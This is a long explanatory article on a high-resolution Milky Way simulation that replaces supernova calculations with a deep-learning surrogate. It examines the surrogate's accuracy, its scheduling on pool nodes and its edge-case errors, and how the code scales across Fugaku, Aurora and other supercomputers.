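N is the number of cells, and the sum has about two million terms, one for each cell in all eight grids. After each example, the ADAM algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. For the 2025 Milky Way simulation, Hirashima and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the value in their earlier papers. They trained on one graphics processor and used the network they had after 100 passes through the 300 examples, or 30,000 rounds of adjustment. By then, the error on data outside the training set had levelled off.

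The loss weights all cells equally, but a blast with a radius of 15 parsecs fills less than seven per cent of the cube, and the fastest gas is in only part of that. A network can therefore have a low average error while getting the most energetic cells wrong. Squared errors also favour blurred predictions. When a network cannot determine which of two neighbouring cells contains a thin shell, spreading the gas over both gives a lower expected error than choosing one.

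### Back to particles, with the same mass

The galaxy code works with particles, so the predicted grid has to become particles again. Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Modeling for Computationally Expensive Simulations of Supernovae in High-Resolution Galaxy Simulations*, treat the predicted density as a map of probabilities. The chance of placing a particle in a given cell is

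p(x, y, z) = ρ(x, y, z) / Σρ

where the sum covers all cells, so a cell with twice the density is twice as likely to receive a particle.

The team draws the particles' positions by Gibbs sampling, which changes one coordinate at a time. Starting from some cell, the method keeps *y* and *z* fixed and draws a new *x*, with probabilities set by the densities of the 64 cells along that line. It then draws a new *y* and a new *z* in the same way. The resulting cell gives one particle's position, and the next round starts from that cell. The team discards the first 1,000 positions because they still depend on the starting point. It shifts each remaining particle by a random distance of up to one cell width in each direction so that no two overlap, and gives the particle the temperature and velocity of its cell.

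The method draws exactly as many particles as went in, and they all have the same mass. The total mass of gas in the cube therefore stays the same, even if the network puts the gas in the wrong places.

Energy and momentum have no such guarantee. Only a few particles are very hot, so a random draw can easily include too many or too few. If the right number is 100, the number drawn is typically off by about 10, or 10 per cent. To limit this error, the team uses the 300 training simulations to fit a formula for the heat that should remain in gas above 10,000 degrees, given the average density within five parsecs of the star before the explosion. If the heat in the sampled particles differs from the formula's value by more than five per cent, the code continues sampling, usually for a few rounds.

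Because of this correction, the amount of hot gas in the final result depends partly on a simple formula with one input, not just on the network. The network predicts where that gas is. The team applies no similar correction to momentum.

In the 2023 tests, the network took 0.2 seconds on one node of Fugaku, and the conversions to and from the grid took a few seconds. The direct simulation of the same explosion took several hours.

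### The first network and what changed

According to the University of Tokyo's *Deep learning speeds up galactic calculations* (2023), Hirashima got the idea for the team's first network, 3D-MIM, when a group at a hackathon applied deep learning to weather forecasting, which also deals with moving fluids. In *3D-Spatiotemporal Forecasting the Expansion of Supernova Shells Using Deep Learning* (2023), Hirashima, Moriwaki and colleagues adapted a network that predicts the next frames of a video. Their version predicted only the density of the gas, in 20 frames, each calculated from the one before.

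A density forecast alone cannot replace a simulation, because the code also needs the temperature and speed of the gas. The team wanted to use the forecast to identify the particles a blast would reach, then simulate them directly in short time steps on a separate group of processors. A formula for a spherical blast could also identify them, but it missed many because real clouds are uneven. In one of the team's simulations, the blast spread as far as the formula predicted on one side, but a dense filament stopped it early on the other.

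The U-Net replaced 3D-MIM later in 2023, and by the 2025 version its predictions took the place of the short steps altogether.

| | 3D-MIM, 2023 | U-Net, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Density | Density, temperature and three velocity components |
| Grid | 32 × 32 × 32 cells | 64 × 64 × 64 cells |
| Width of a cell | 1.9 pc | 0.94 pc |
| Time covered | 20 steps of about 7,000 years | One step of 100,000 years |
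| Training simulations | 300 | 300 |
| Use | Finding the gas that needs short steps | Replacing the short steps |

The number of training simulations stayed the same even though the task became much harder. The 3D-MIM paper had warned that replacing the calculation reliably in all the conditions found in a galaxy would take an extreme number of simulations. For 3D-MIM, the team had made 48 versions of each simulation by flipping the cube and swapping its axes. This teaches a network that a blast has no preferred direction, but it doesn't add examples with new gas densities.

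When Hirashima and colleagues tested 3D-MIM on uniform gas, which was not in its training data, it was less accurate at a density outside its training range. At 56 atoms per cubic centimetre, within the range, the predicted shell had about the right radius. At 190, well outside it, the network correctly predicted a smaller shell but got the size slightly wrong. The team concluded that the network had not fully learned how the radius depends on density.

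### Where the box is too small

The formula they used to check the radius is the Sedov solution, which describes a spherical explosion in uniform gas that loses no heat:

R = ξ (E/ρ)^(1/5) t^(2/5)

Here E is the energy of the explosion, ρ the density of the gas, t the time since the explosion, and ξ a constant of about 1.15 for this kind of gas. For 10⁵¹ ergs, 100,000 years and 40 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, with the usual share of helium, R is about 15 parsecs. The cube's nearest faces are 30 parsecs from the star, so the blast fits inside.

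The blast goes farther in thinner gas. At 0.1 atoms per cubic centimetre, the density is 400 times lower, so the radius is larger by the fifth root of 400, or 3.3, and reaches about 50 parsecs. The blast would have left the cube long before the 100,000 years were over. A network limited to the cube could not change the gas outside it, and because the number of particles stays fixed, gas that should have left would remain inside.

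Real gas also cools, which makes the blast smaller than the formula predicts. Once the gas swept up in the shell starts to radiate strongly, the shell loses the pressure driving it outwards and slows down. By a standard estimate, this happens after about 6,000 years in gas with 40 atoms per cubic centimetre and after about 150,000 years in gas with 0.1. So cooling mainly shrinks the blasts in dense gas, which already fit in the cube, and has little effect on the ones in thin gas that are too large for it.

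Hirashima and colleagues therefore use the network only where the gas has more than one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre. In thinner gas, the main code calculates the blast directly. Supernovae commonly occur in thin gas, since the first explosion in a star cluster often clears a bubble around later ones. The team chose the threshold because the code can safely calculate thin gas in long steps, but the threshold also suits the size of the cube. By the Sedov formula, the blast reaches 30 parsecs after 100,000 years if the density is 1.25 atoms per cubic centimetre, which is close to the threshold.

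The longest safe step also depends on the particle mass, by the 5/6 rule. Hirashima and colleagues calculated a step of about 2,000 years at the density threshold for the particles of four solar masses in their dwarf galaxy. For the particles of 0.75 solar masses in the 2025 Milky Way simulation, the step is about 500 years, but that simulation also used steps of 2,000 years. If the threshold was still one atom per cubic centimetre, explosions in gas slightly below that density were calculated in steps about four times longer than the team's own rule allows.

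On the other side of the threshold, between one and about 40 atoms per cubic centimetre, the network is applied to clouds that are thinner on average than any in its training data. At one atom per cubic centimetre, the cube contains only about 5,000 solar masses of gas, so most of its cells contain no particles. The training clouds have gaps with gas this thin, but none of the training cubes is this thin throughout. Adding training clouds with lower average densities would be the obvious remedy.

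### Errors in energy and momentum

Hirashima and colleagues tested the U-Net on the 100 explosions they had kept out of training. They compared the gas's total heat and total outward momentum after 100,000 years. Neither total has a fixed correct value, because the gas radiates energy even in the direct simulations. The team therefore simulated each explosion again directly, with the same initial turbulence but with particles of 10 solar masses, and checked whether the network or this coarser simulation came closer to the original.

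The network was clearly better than the coarser simulations at predicting heat. Its results were scattered around the correct values, while the coarser simulations consistently had too little heat left. This difference matters more than the size of any single error, because a consistent loss adds up over many explosions while random errors largely cancel out. Roughly two stars explode in the Milky Way each century, or 20,000 in a million years.

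Momentum was harder to predict. The 2023 paper describes the network as only slightly better than the coarser simulations, and in the 2024 slides Hirashima and colleagues note that both were biased. They explain that fewer cells have high momentum than high heat, so the network has fewer examples to learn from and the sampling can more easily miss them. In dense clouds, errors in momentum matter more than errors in heat, because the heat soon radiates away while the momentum keeps pushing the surrounding gas.

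The coarser simulations are a demanding comparison in one respect, because their particles are far lighter than the 400-solar-mass particles in the best earlier simulation of a galaxy as heavy as the Milky Way. But all the test clouds were made the same way as the training clouds, so the results do not measure the network's errors at other densities.

The network reproduced the lopsided shell and the hot bubble inside it, but its shell was fuzzier than in the direct simulation, and it was less accurate for the tangled motions near the centre. Hirashima and colleagues attributed the fuzziness to the grid and suggested using 128 cells on a side, though the 2025 version still used 64. The finer grid would require training simulations with particles of about 0.1 solar masses, because cells half as wide have an eighth of the volume and would otherwise be mostly empty.

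A prediction also has to work as a starting point for the ordinary calculation. To check this, Hirashima and colleagues put the predicted particles back into a simulated cloud and ran the simulation until 400,000 years after the explosion. The shell kept expanding smoothly, with no sign of the sudden jolt that badly mismatched pressures and velocities would have caused.

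## Inserting the predictions into the running galaxy

In the 2025 version, Hirashima and colleagues divided the supercomputer into two groups of nodes that work at the same time, because stopping a simulation on 150,000 nodes for every prediction would waste a lot of computing time. The main nodes (148,896 in the largest run) advance the galaxy, and about 50 pool nodes run the network. *ASURA-FDPS-ML* had already used this arrangement for a dwarf galaxy.

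### One supernova, from detection to replacement

The main nodes move particles with a leapfrog scheme, a more accurate version of the simple rule for updating velocities and positions. It changes the velocities for half a time step, moves the particles, recalculates the accelerations at the new positions, and then changes the velocities for the other half:

**v**(half) = **v**(old) + **a**(old) Δt/2

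**x**(new) = **x**(old) + **v**(half) Δt

**v**(new) = **v**(half) + **a**(new) Δt/2

A conventional code ends each pass by choosing the length of the next time step, but Hirashima and colleagues keep it at 2,000 years. Their loop has eight stages:

1. Identify the stars that will explode within the next 2,000 years.
2. Copy the gas particles in a 60 pc cube around each of these stars to a pool node, which starts on the prediction.
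3. Advance every particle on the main nodes by 2,000 years, without adding any energy from the new explosions.
4. Receive any predictions that are now due, and replace the corresponding gas particles, matching them by identity number.
5. Redraw the region of space that each main node handles, and move particles to their new nodes.
6. Turn cold, dense gas into stars, and calculate how the gas heats and cools.
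7. Recalculate the pressure forces, because the temperatures have changed.
8. Go back to stage 1.

Suppose a massive star is due to explode 1,200 years into the coming step. The code calculates this from the star's age and expected lifetime, which in the dwarf-galaxy version depends on its mass and its share of heavy elements. The code copies the gas at the start of the step, so the prediction in effect begins 1,200 years early. This error is at most 2,000 years, or two per cent of the forecast period. The radius of a blast grows roughly as t^(2/5), so the error changes the predicted radius by less than one per cent.

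At the density of the training clouds, the cube contains nearly 290,000 gas particles of 0.75 solar masses each, about a seventh of one main node's load. The main nodes keep the original particles and continue to move them. For the next 50 steps, the cloud remains cold, orbits the galaxy and may form stars, as if the massive star had not exploded.

On the fiftieth pass, the simulated galaxy reaches the date of the prediction. Each particle has a permanent identity number, so the code can find the original gas particles even after they have moved. It replaces their positions, velocities and temperatures with the predicted ones. This may move some particles into another node's region, so the code exchanges particles between nodes after the replacement.

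The matching keeps the amount of gas constant, but the sampling method draws new positions from the predicted density, so a predicted particle does not correspond to any particular original particle. This could affect the chemistry, because each gas particle has its own share of oxygen and iron. If the code assigns identity numbers to the new positions at random, it shuffles those elements across the cube. Hirashima and colleagues do not explain how they pair numbers with positions, or how they add the elements from the new explosion to the predicted gas.

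After the replacement, the main nodes treat the gas like any other. The fixed step is safe only if the returned gas has thinned and cooled enough, which Hirashima and colleagues checked in the dwarf galaxy. On average, 0.08 gas particles per snapshot needed a step shorter than 2,000 years, and the shortest step needed was about 1,400 years. But the gas particles in that test had four solar masses each, so by the 5/6 rule the result does not apply to the lighter particles of the Milky Way run.

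The eight stages also leave out explosions in gas below the network's density threshold, which the main nodes calculate directly.

### Why there are 50 pool nodes

One pool node takes all the supernovae that occur in one time step, and the next node takes those in the following step. The first node's predictions are due after

100,000 years / 2,000 years = 50 steps

so it is free for new work on pass 51. The code needs 49 other nodes for the passes in between, which makes 50. With steps of 500 years, the same rule would require 200.

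A step took 20 seconds in the largest run, which gives each of the 50 pool nodes 1,000 seconds to process the explosions from one step. At two supernovae a century, there are about 40 per step. If the prediction and the conversions take five seconds per explosion, the node finishes in 200 seconds and is idle for the other 800. Ten nodes could therefore be enough, but this would save little because 50 nodes are only about 0.03 per cent of the machine. Hirashima and colleagues point out that the spare time would allow a larger network.

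The code does not insert a finished prediction right away because that would put gas from the future next to gas from the present. A network with a shorter forecast period would reduce the wait, but it would return gas that was still too hot and dense for timesteps of 2,000 years. According to Hirashima and colleagues, a blast in dense gas is driven by the hot gas inside it for about 100,000 years, after which the shell coasts on its momentum.

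Gough quotes the 2026 paper's description of modelling supernova feedback "self-consistently within a galactic-scale simulation". This is fair in that the simulated galaxy determines where and when stars explode, and the results affect its later history. But the surroundings do not react to the blast for 100,000 years. A snapshot of the simulated galaxy also lacks all supernova remnants younger than that in dense gas. The 2026 paper uses Cassiopeia A, a remnant about 350 years old, to illustrate the structures found in galaxies, but a remnant that young could appear in this simulation only in thin gas.

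The wait also limits what the largest 2025 run can show about the method. RIKEN says that run covered 10,000 years, which is only five steps. Pool nodes could have received gas and made predictions, but the run ended before any of those predictions would have been due. Evidence that the whole loop works has to come from smaller simulations, such as the dwarf galaxy. The team also simulated a galaxy like the Milky Way with 3.4 billion particles. That run covered 67 million years, or 670 times the wait, according to the title of its video on AstroArts.

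### What changed in 2026

The 2026 version has the same forecast period, according to *Simulatie van de Melkweg bereikt recordresolutie met behulp van drie supercomputers* (Nouwen, 2026), a Dutch article based on the University of Tokyo's announcement. The article does not give the new step for the whole galaxy, but it says the simulation runs about 20 times faster than one that calculates the explosions in the usual detail, which is the ratio of a 2,000-year step to a 100-year one. Hirashima also compared steps of about these two lengths in slides from February 2026. The step is therefore probably still 2,000 years, and a new set of predictions would still be due 50 steps after the copying.

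The number of gas particles in a cube may have changed much more. If each particle has about 0.04 solar masses, as scaling from the 2025 model suggests, a cube at the training density contains more than five million, or about 20 for each cell of the network's grid, compared with roughly one in 2025. The network cannot place gas more precisely than its cells, which were almost a parsec wide. Unless the team has refined the grid, the gas that the network returns around a recent supernova has less detail than the gas outside the cube, and using lighter particles does not restore that detail.

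It is also unclear which processors the network runs on now. In 2025, it ran on general-purpose processors (CPUs), like most of the galaxy calculation, because Hirashima and colleagues wanted to avoid a new bottleneck from moving data to and from graphics processors (GPUs). They rewrote the prediction code in C++ and optimised it separately for Fugaku's Arm processors and for the x86 processors common in other machines. The 2026 code runs efficiently on GPUs from three makers, but Gough, Nouwen and AstroArts do not say whether the network moved to them too. Leaving it on CPUs would have little effect on the simulation's speed, because a slow prediction causes no delay as long as it arrives within the 50 steps.

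### Gas that crosses the faces of the cube

The network's output contains exactly the gas that was in the cube when the code copied it. Hirashima and colleagues justify this by assuming that the cold gas barely moves before the code inserts the output into the galaxy.

This is reasonable for random motions. Gas moving at 10 kilometres per second travels about one parsec in 100,000 years, so only a few per cent of the gas in the cube crosses a face. When the prediction returns, the code moves particles that have left the cube back inside, because they are on its list. Particles that have entered are not on the list, so they stay where they are among the predicted gas. The total mass remains correct, but the gas just inside the faces becomes slightly too dense and the gas just outside slightly too thin.

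Orbital motion is far larger. Gas near the Sun circles the galaxy at about 230 kilometres per second, so it covers more than 23 parsecs during the 100,000-year wait, over a third of the cube's width. The code therefore has to move the predicted cube along with its cloud. It also has to measure the velocities it gives the network relative to the cloud, because the training clouds did not orbit anything. Hirashima and colleagues do not describe either correction, but the code presumably makes both, since otherwise every explosion near the Sun's orbit would set its cloud back by 23 parsecs. Once the cube moves with the cloud, the remaining error is small. The inner side of the cube completes an orbit slightly sooner than the outer side, but this shifts one side relative to the other by less than 0.2 parsecs during the wait.

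Momentum is not exactly conserved at the faces either. While the prediction is pending, the gas on each side of a face pushes on the other. The replacement then erases the effect of this push on the gas inside, but not on the gas outside. At a typical pressure for gas in the disc, the push on one face over the whole wait adds up to about 750 M☉ km/s. A supernova shell ends up with roughly 300,000 M☉ km/s, and the pushes on opposite faces largely cancel. The network's own momentum errors, which the team does not correct, are probably more important.

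The faces matter more when the blast reaches them, as it can in gas only just dense enough for the network. The blast should affect the gas outside as soon as it arrives, but in the simulation it has no effect there until the code inserts the prediction, which suddenly puts hot, fast-moving gas next to the gas outside. Hirashima and colleagues apply no special treatment at the faces. Their test of putting predicted gas back into a cloud ran smoothly, but at that cloud's density the shell would have been only about halfway to the faces.

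### Stars that should not have formed

During the wait, the cloud on the main nodes stays cold and can form stars from gas that the blast should already have heated or scattered. The dwarf-galaxy version makes it possible to estimate how many. In that version, gas may form stars if it has at least 100 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, is no warmer than 100 degrees above absolute zero, and is flowing together. The chance that an eligible gas particle turns into a star in one step is

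p = 1 − exp(−0.02 × (m(gas)/m(star)) × Δt/t(dyn))

where m(gas) is the mass of the gas particle, m(star) is the average mass of a new star, and t(dyn) = 1/√(4πGρ) is the dynamical time, a measure of how quickly gravity acts in gas of density ρ. The formula turns about two per cent of the eligible gas into stars per dynamical time, which is about 2.3 million years at 100 atoms per cubic centimetre. In 100,000 years, that is less than 0.1 per cent.

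According to the Sedov formula, a blast in a typical training cloud sweeps up about 14,000 solar masses of gas in this time. If all of that gas formed stars at the rate for 100 atoms per cubic centimetre, the delay would produce about 12 solar masses of excess stars, compared with the roughly 100 solar masses of stars that a galaxy forms for each supernova. The real excess should be smaller in such a cloud, because much of the gas is too thin to form stars and the blast takes time to reach all of it. But stars form about three times as fast in gas that is ten times denser.

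These stars also complicate the replacement, because the returned prediction still includes the gas particles that became stars. If the code added those particles, it would count the same matter twice. Hirashima and colleagues do not say what the code does in this case or discuss the unwanted stars.

### A second explosion before the first prediction arrives

With 40 supernovae in each step and a wait of 50 steps, as many as 2,000 cubes are pending at once. Seen from above, each covers 3,600 square parsecs. If the cubes did not overlap, they would cover

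2,000 × 3,600 / (π × 10,000²) = 0.023

or about two per cent of a disc with a radius of 10,000 parsecs. That is also the chance that a star exploding at a random place lies inside a pending cube. But two cubes overlap whenever their centres are less than 60 parsecs apart in every direction, and the area in which this can happen is four times as large. If all the explosions were at the same height in the disc, about nine per cent of new cubes would overlap a pending one.

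The table assumes one supernova per 100 solar masses of stars, spread evenly over 35 million years. Massive stars actually explode in clusters, which makes overlap much more common.

| Mass of cluster (solar masses) | Supernovae | Average interval | Chance that the next comes within 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.5 million years | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 350,000 years | 25% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 35,000 years | 94% |

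Suppose one star explodes in year 0 and its neighbour in year 60,000. The first prediction is not due until year 100,000, so the cloud on the main nodes is still intact when the second star explodes, and the code sends a copy of it to another pool node. In year 100,000, the first prediction replaces the cloud with a hot bubble inside a shell. The second prediction arrives in year 160,000. It was made from a copy without the first explosion, and it covers nearly the same particles. If the code follows the eight stages literally, the second prediction overwrites the first bubble, and the gas shows the effect of only one explosion.

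Hirashima and colleagues have a rule for repeated explosions. The network handles the first one in a dense region, which thins the gas. Once the network's prediction is in place, the density is below the threshold, so the main nodes calculate later explosions directly. The researchers give no rule for explosions that occur before then.

Even so, the thin-gas rule limits how many explosions lose their effect. In the largest cluster in the table, about three more stars explode during the first wait, and their predictions all return before year 200,000. Until then, these predictions can overwrite one another and any explosions that the main nodes have calculated directly in the same gas. If the bubble stays thin after that, the main nodes calculate all the later explosions directly, and only about six of the cluster's thousand supernovae would lose their effect. In the dwarf galaxy run with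 the network, explosions were most common where the gas had about a thousandth of an atom per cubic centimetre, so many of them never went to the pool. The 2,000 pending cubes are therefore an upper estimate.

The early explosions may still have an effect disproportionate to their number, because they open the bubble in which later ones go off. Astronomers disagree about whether the clustering of supernovae or the low density around them does more to drive gas out of a galaxy. Hirashima and colleagues consider the two closely linked, since clustered explosions create the low density.

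The thin-gas rule also does not cover a star that explodes in the same cloud but outside the first bubble. If the second star is 20 parsecs from the first, the gas around it may still be dense. The network then receives a cloud with a large hot hole on one side, but it was trained only on clouds with no earlier explosion. Hirashima lists average training densities of 4 to 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre in the 2026 slides, a much wider range than the 40 to 60 in the team's 2024 slides. The wider range should help with thin clouds, but the network still has no training examples of a blast breaking into an existing bubble.

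## Running one code on supercomputers with different processors

The surrogate model keeps the time step long, but the code still has to move trillions of particles every step. In 2026, the team did this on Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER, all among the world's five fastest supercomputers that June. Frontier's graphics processors come from AMD, Aurora's from Intel and JUPITER's from NVIDIA.

The three supercomputers ran the code separately, although Kwiatkowski's headline says that the simulation links them and Gough describes them as harnessed together. Kwiatkowski's article says only that the team adapted the software to each machine, Gough writes that each one ran the same software, and AstroArts reports high efficiency on each.

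Linking the supercomputers would also have been impractical. A fast connection between research centres transmits about 50 gigabytes a second. At that rate, sending the masses, positions and velocities of one per cent of the 5.4 trillion particles from one site to another would take a minute, and the code would have to do this in every step.

Aurora probably ran the largest simulation. AstroArts mentions calculations with up to five trillion particles, apparently a rounded figure, and in the same sentence gives Aurora's speed as 144 billion particles per second. At that speed, one step with 5.4 trillion particles takes

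5.4 trillion / 144 billion = 37.5 seconds

AstroArts does not give the number of nodes. The most detailed measurements are of the code's 2025 version, which the team tested on three other machines: Fugaku, the Rusty cluster at the Flatiron Institute in New York, and Miyabi in Japan.

### Dividing up a crowded galaxy

The code uses a software library called FDPS, the Framework for Developing Particle Simulators. Researchers supply the formulas for the forces, and FDPS divides the particles among the nodes, transfers them between nodes when they cross a boundary, and finds which ones act on each other. Programmers therefore do not have to rewrite the code for these tasks for each new simulation.

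FDPS assigns each node a box-shaped region of space. The largest 2025 run used a 47 × 48 × 66 grid of boxes, one for each of the 148,896 main nodes. The boxes differ greatly in size because the code places the boundaries so that each node has a similar amount of work. If the boxes were equal in size, a few nodes would have most of the galaxy and the rest would be mostly idle.

The galactic centre makes this division difficult. Boxes and particles crowd together there and in the thin disc, and many of the boxes are long and narrow. A box measuring 10 × 1 × 0.1 has the same volume as a cube with sides of 1 but 3.7 times the surface area, so more particles lie near its boundary and there is more data to exchange.

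Particles also leave narrow boxes sooner. A star moving at 200 kilometres per second travels 0.4 parsecs in a 2,000-year step. If all the stars in a box four parsecs thick moved at that speed straight towards the same broad face, a tenth of them would leave in one step.

Gas particles need pressure calculations as well as gravity, so giving every node the same number of particles would not balance the work either. Hirashima and colleagues adjusted how particles were divided among the nodes to minimise the total time for both, so some nodes finish their gravity calculations well before others.

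### From N² to N log N

Once each node has its particles, it sorts them into a tree, using a method Josh Barnes and Piet Hut published in 1986. The code puts a cube around the particles, divides it into eight smaller cubes, divides each of those into eight, and continues until each cube has only a few particles. If the first cube is 400,000 parsecs wide, enough to hold the whole dark matter halo, it takes 19 rounds to reach cubes less than a parsec wide. For each cube, the code records the total mass and the centre of mass.

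To calculate the gravity on a particle, the code starts with the largest cell and applies a test:

l / d < θ

Here l is the width of the cell, d is its distance from the particle, and θ is a limit the researchers choose, often around 0.5. If the cell passes, the code treats everything in it as one heavy particle at its centre of mass. Otherwise, the code tests the eight smaller cells inside it. For a cell 100 parsecs wide and 1,000 parsecs away, the error in its pull is at most about (l/d)², or one per cent.

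The number of terms for each particle then grows roughly as log N, so the total grows as N log N. In the largest 2025 run, gravity took 1.47 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per step, at 27 operations per term. That is about 18,000 terms per particle, compared with 300 billion in a direct sum. The 18-fold increase in particles from 2025 to 2026 would make a direct sum take 324 times as long, but it makes the tree calculation take only about 20 times as long.

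Going through the tree separately for every particle would still be slow, because the processor has to fetch cells from scattered places in memory. The code therefore makes one list of cells and particles for a whole group of neighbouring particles. With larger groups, it goes through the tree fewer times, but the lists are longer and require more arithmetic. Hirashima and colleagues got the best results with groups of about 2,000 particles on Fugaku and 65,000 on Miyabi. Miyabi's graphics processors do arithmetic so fast that the extra work takes less time than the memory access it saves.

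### Sending the tree to other nodes

A node can build a tree only from its own particles, but the gravity of the whole galaxy acts on them. Each node works out which parts of its tree every other node needs and sends only those. A node whose particles lie on the far side of the disc may need only a few large cells, while a neighbouring node needs small cells and single particles near the shared boundary. A node's own tree and the parts it receives form its local essential tree, which is enough to calculate the gravity on its particles without storing the whole galaxy.

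Every node has data to send to every other node. Sending it all directly on Fugaku would take more than 22 billion messages per exchange, so the team sends it in three stages. Each node exchanges data first with only the 46 other nodes in its row of the grid, then with the 47 others in its column, and finally with the 65 others along the third direction. At each stage, a node bundles all the data that must go to the same next node.

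Each node thus exchanges messages with 158 others instead of 148,895. Nodes send some data up to three times as a result, but this takes less time than preparing and receiving a separate message for every other node. The number of partners per node grows only as the cube root of the total number of nodes. On Fugaku, the three stages also match the physical layout of the network, whose links form a grid that wraps around at the edges. On Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER, groups of nodes connect directly to one another, so these machines benefit from fewer messages but not from a matching layout.

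Simulating gas requires further communication between nodes. Gas pressure acts only between neighbouring particles, but the code must first find a smoothing length for each gas particle that includes the right number of neighbours. It starts with an estimate, counts the neighbours, and adjusts the length, usually in two rounds. Each round requires nodes to exchange data. In thin gas, the smoothing length can be so large that the neighbours are spread over several nodes.

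### Writing the force routines for each processor

Most of the code's arithmetic is in a few short routines that calculate the force between two particles. The fastest way to write these routines depends on the processor. Modern processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, but they differ in how many numbers they can handle, how long each operation takes, and how many intermediate results they can hold in registers.

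The team's program PIKG, the Particle-particle Interaction Kernel Generator, writes these routines. A researcher describes the force in a simple language, and PIKG translates the description into code for a particular processor. For Fugaku's processors, this code is about 500 lines long. A multiplication on these processors takes nine clock cycles, so the routine should work on several particles at once to avoid waiting. The processor has too few registers (its fastest storage) to do this with a long calculation, so PIKG splits the calculation into shorter loops, although saving and reloading the intermediate results takes some extra time.

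The benefit of tailored code is clearest on Rusty, where Hirashima and colleagues generated two versions for the same AMD processors. The version for the older instruction set, AVX2, calculated gas forces at 22 per cent of the processor's theoretical top speed. The version for the newer one, AVX-512, reached 62 per cent of the same top speed. The gas routines calculate the SPH weights using a small table, which fits in the registers with AVX-512 but has to be read from memory with AVX2.

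FDPS and PIKG let the code store numbers in double precision but do most of the arithmetic in single precision, which is twice as fast on Fugaku. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, compared with about 16 for double precision. At the Sun's distance from the centre, around 8,000 parsecs, single precision would round positions to about 0.0005 parsecs, and in the outer halo to nearly 0.01. The code therefore stores positions and velocities in double precision. Before calculating forces on a group of particles, it subtracts a reference position near the group from every position involved. The remaining distances to nearby particles are only a few parsecs, which single precision can represent to better than a millionth of a parsec. Rounding errors are larger for distant particles, but tiny compared with their distance.

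The next table compares the force routines run alone with the gravity calculation in a simulation of a whole galaxy. Percentages are of the top single-precision speed, and a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Rusty figures are for AVX-512.

| | Fugaku | Rusty | Miyabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor used for gravity | Fujitsu CPU | AMD CPU | NVIDIA GPU |
| Nodes | 148,900 | 193 | 1,024 |
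| Gravity routine alone | 29.4% | 69.1% | 38.0% |
| Gas density routine alone | 17.1% | 66.8% | 0.64% |
| Gas force routine alone | 15.4% | 62.1% | 2.8% |
| Gravity in a whole galaxy | 9.9% | 35.5% | 8.1% |
| Gravity speed in a whole galaxy | 90.2 petaflops | 0.863 petaflops | 5.60 petaflops |

The GPU results show that the code still needed much work before the 2026 version. One of Miyabi's GPUs calculated gravity about 14 times as fast as a whole Fugaku processor, but gas forces only twice as fast and gas densities about half as fast. In the 2025 galaxy runs, the code used GPUs only for gravity and CPUs for the gas calculations.

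That division would waste most of an exascale machine's speed, because GPUs provide nearly all of it. Hirashima's slides from February 2026 mention CUDA and SYCL, two programming systems for moving the code to GPUs. CUDA is NVIDIA's system, so it suits JUPITER, which has the same type of GH200 chip as Miyabi. SYCL is an open standard and the main system for Aurora's Intel GPUs. SYCL code can also be compiled for AMD GPUs like Frontier's, so the team may have used it there too.

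### Where the 20 seconds went

One step with 300 billion particles took 20.3 seconds on nearly all of Fugaku. The code averaged 8.2 petaflops over the step, or 0.9 per cent of the top speed of the nodes it used. During the gravity calculation alone, it reached 90.2 petaflops, or 9.9 per cent.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging tree data | 3.9 | 19% |
| Dividing the galaxy and moving particles between nodes | 3.9 | 19% |
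| Calculating gravity | 1.6 | 8% |
| Everything else | 10.9 | 54% |

The last row includes building the trees, finding the smoothing lengths and calculating the gas forces. Gravity accounted for 88 per cent of the arithmetic but only 8 per cent of the time, so doubling the speed of the gravity routine would have saved less than a second per step. The low overall efficiency comes mainly from the parts of the code that move data or search through memory.

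Even for gravity, 9.9 per cent is only a third of what the routine achieved by itself. Hirashima and colleagues attribute the low figure to the way they divided the galaxy among the nodes. They balanced the combined work of gravity and gas, so some nodes had more gravity to calculate than others, and the measured time runs until the slowest node has finished.

Some of the 20 seconds went to redrawing the boxes and moving particles between nodes, which the code did in every step of the test. Hirashima and colleagues say this doesn't need to be done that often. If the code did it only every tenth step, the average step would take about 17 seconds.

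### Weak and strong scaling

Researchers measure how well a code uses additional nodes in two ways. In a weak scaling test, they increase the total number of particles in proportion to the number of nodes, so the time per step ideally stays constant. In a strong scaling test, they spread the same simulation over more nodes, so doubling the nodes ideally halves the time.

For weak scaling, Hirashima and colleagues gave each Fugaku node two million particles and increased the number of nodes from 128 to 148,896. They kept the galaxy's size and mass fixed and made its particles lighter, because it is hard to build a larger galaxy that is otherwise the same. The tree calculation needs more work per particle as N grows, so they allowed for that when calculating the efficiency E:

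E = (t(128 nodes) / t(148,896 nodes)) × (log N(148,896 nodes) / log N(128 nodes))

The result was 54 per cent. The second factor is about 1.36, so a step must have taken about eight seconds on 128 nodes. A step took 12 seconds longer on the full machine, and the larger tree accounts for about three of those seconds. Communication and the increasingly narrow boxes account for most of the other nine.

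This is a good result for a machine with more than 1,000 times as many nodes, and it supports the decision to move all particles together.

Strong scaling is harder because adding nodes leaves each one with less to calculate, but they still have to communicate. In one test, the team ran about 150 billion particles on 67,680 to 148,896 nodes. With more nodes, the force calculations sped up almost ideally, but exchanging particles and tree data became the bottleneck. According to Hirashima, communication already takes significant time at around 20,000 nodes.

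If the team doubled the number of nodes used for the largest run without adding particles, the simulation would be only about 1.4 times as fast. A step would take 14 seconds, assuming the two exchanges still took 7.8 seconds and everything else took half as long. Even this estimate is optimistic, because finding the smoothing lengths also involves communication.

Exascale machines have an advantage here because they have fewer, much more powerful nodes. If the 2026 simulation used all of Aurora's roughly 10,600 nodes, each had about 510 million particles, compared with two million on Fugaku. As a box gets larger, the share of its particles near a face shrinks, because volume grows faster than surface area. With 250 times as many particles in a box of the same shape, that share is about six times smaller, so the nodes spend less of their time on exchanges.

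### From Fugaku to Aurora

Fugaku processed 300 billion particles in 20.3 seconds, or almost 15 billion per second. Aurora processed 144 billion per second, about ten times as many. Aurora's theoretical top speed, about two exaflops, is only slightly more than twice that of the Fugaku nodes in single precision, so most of the gain must come from using the machine better.

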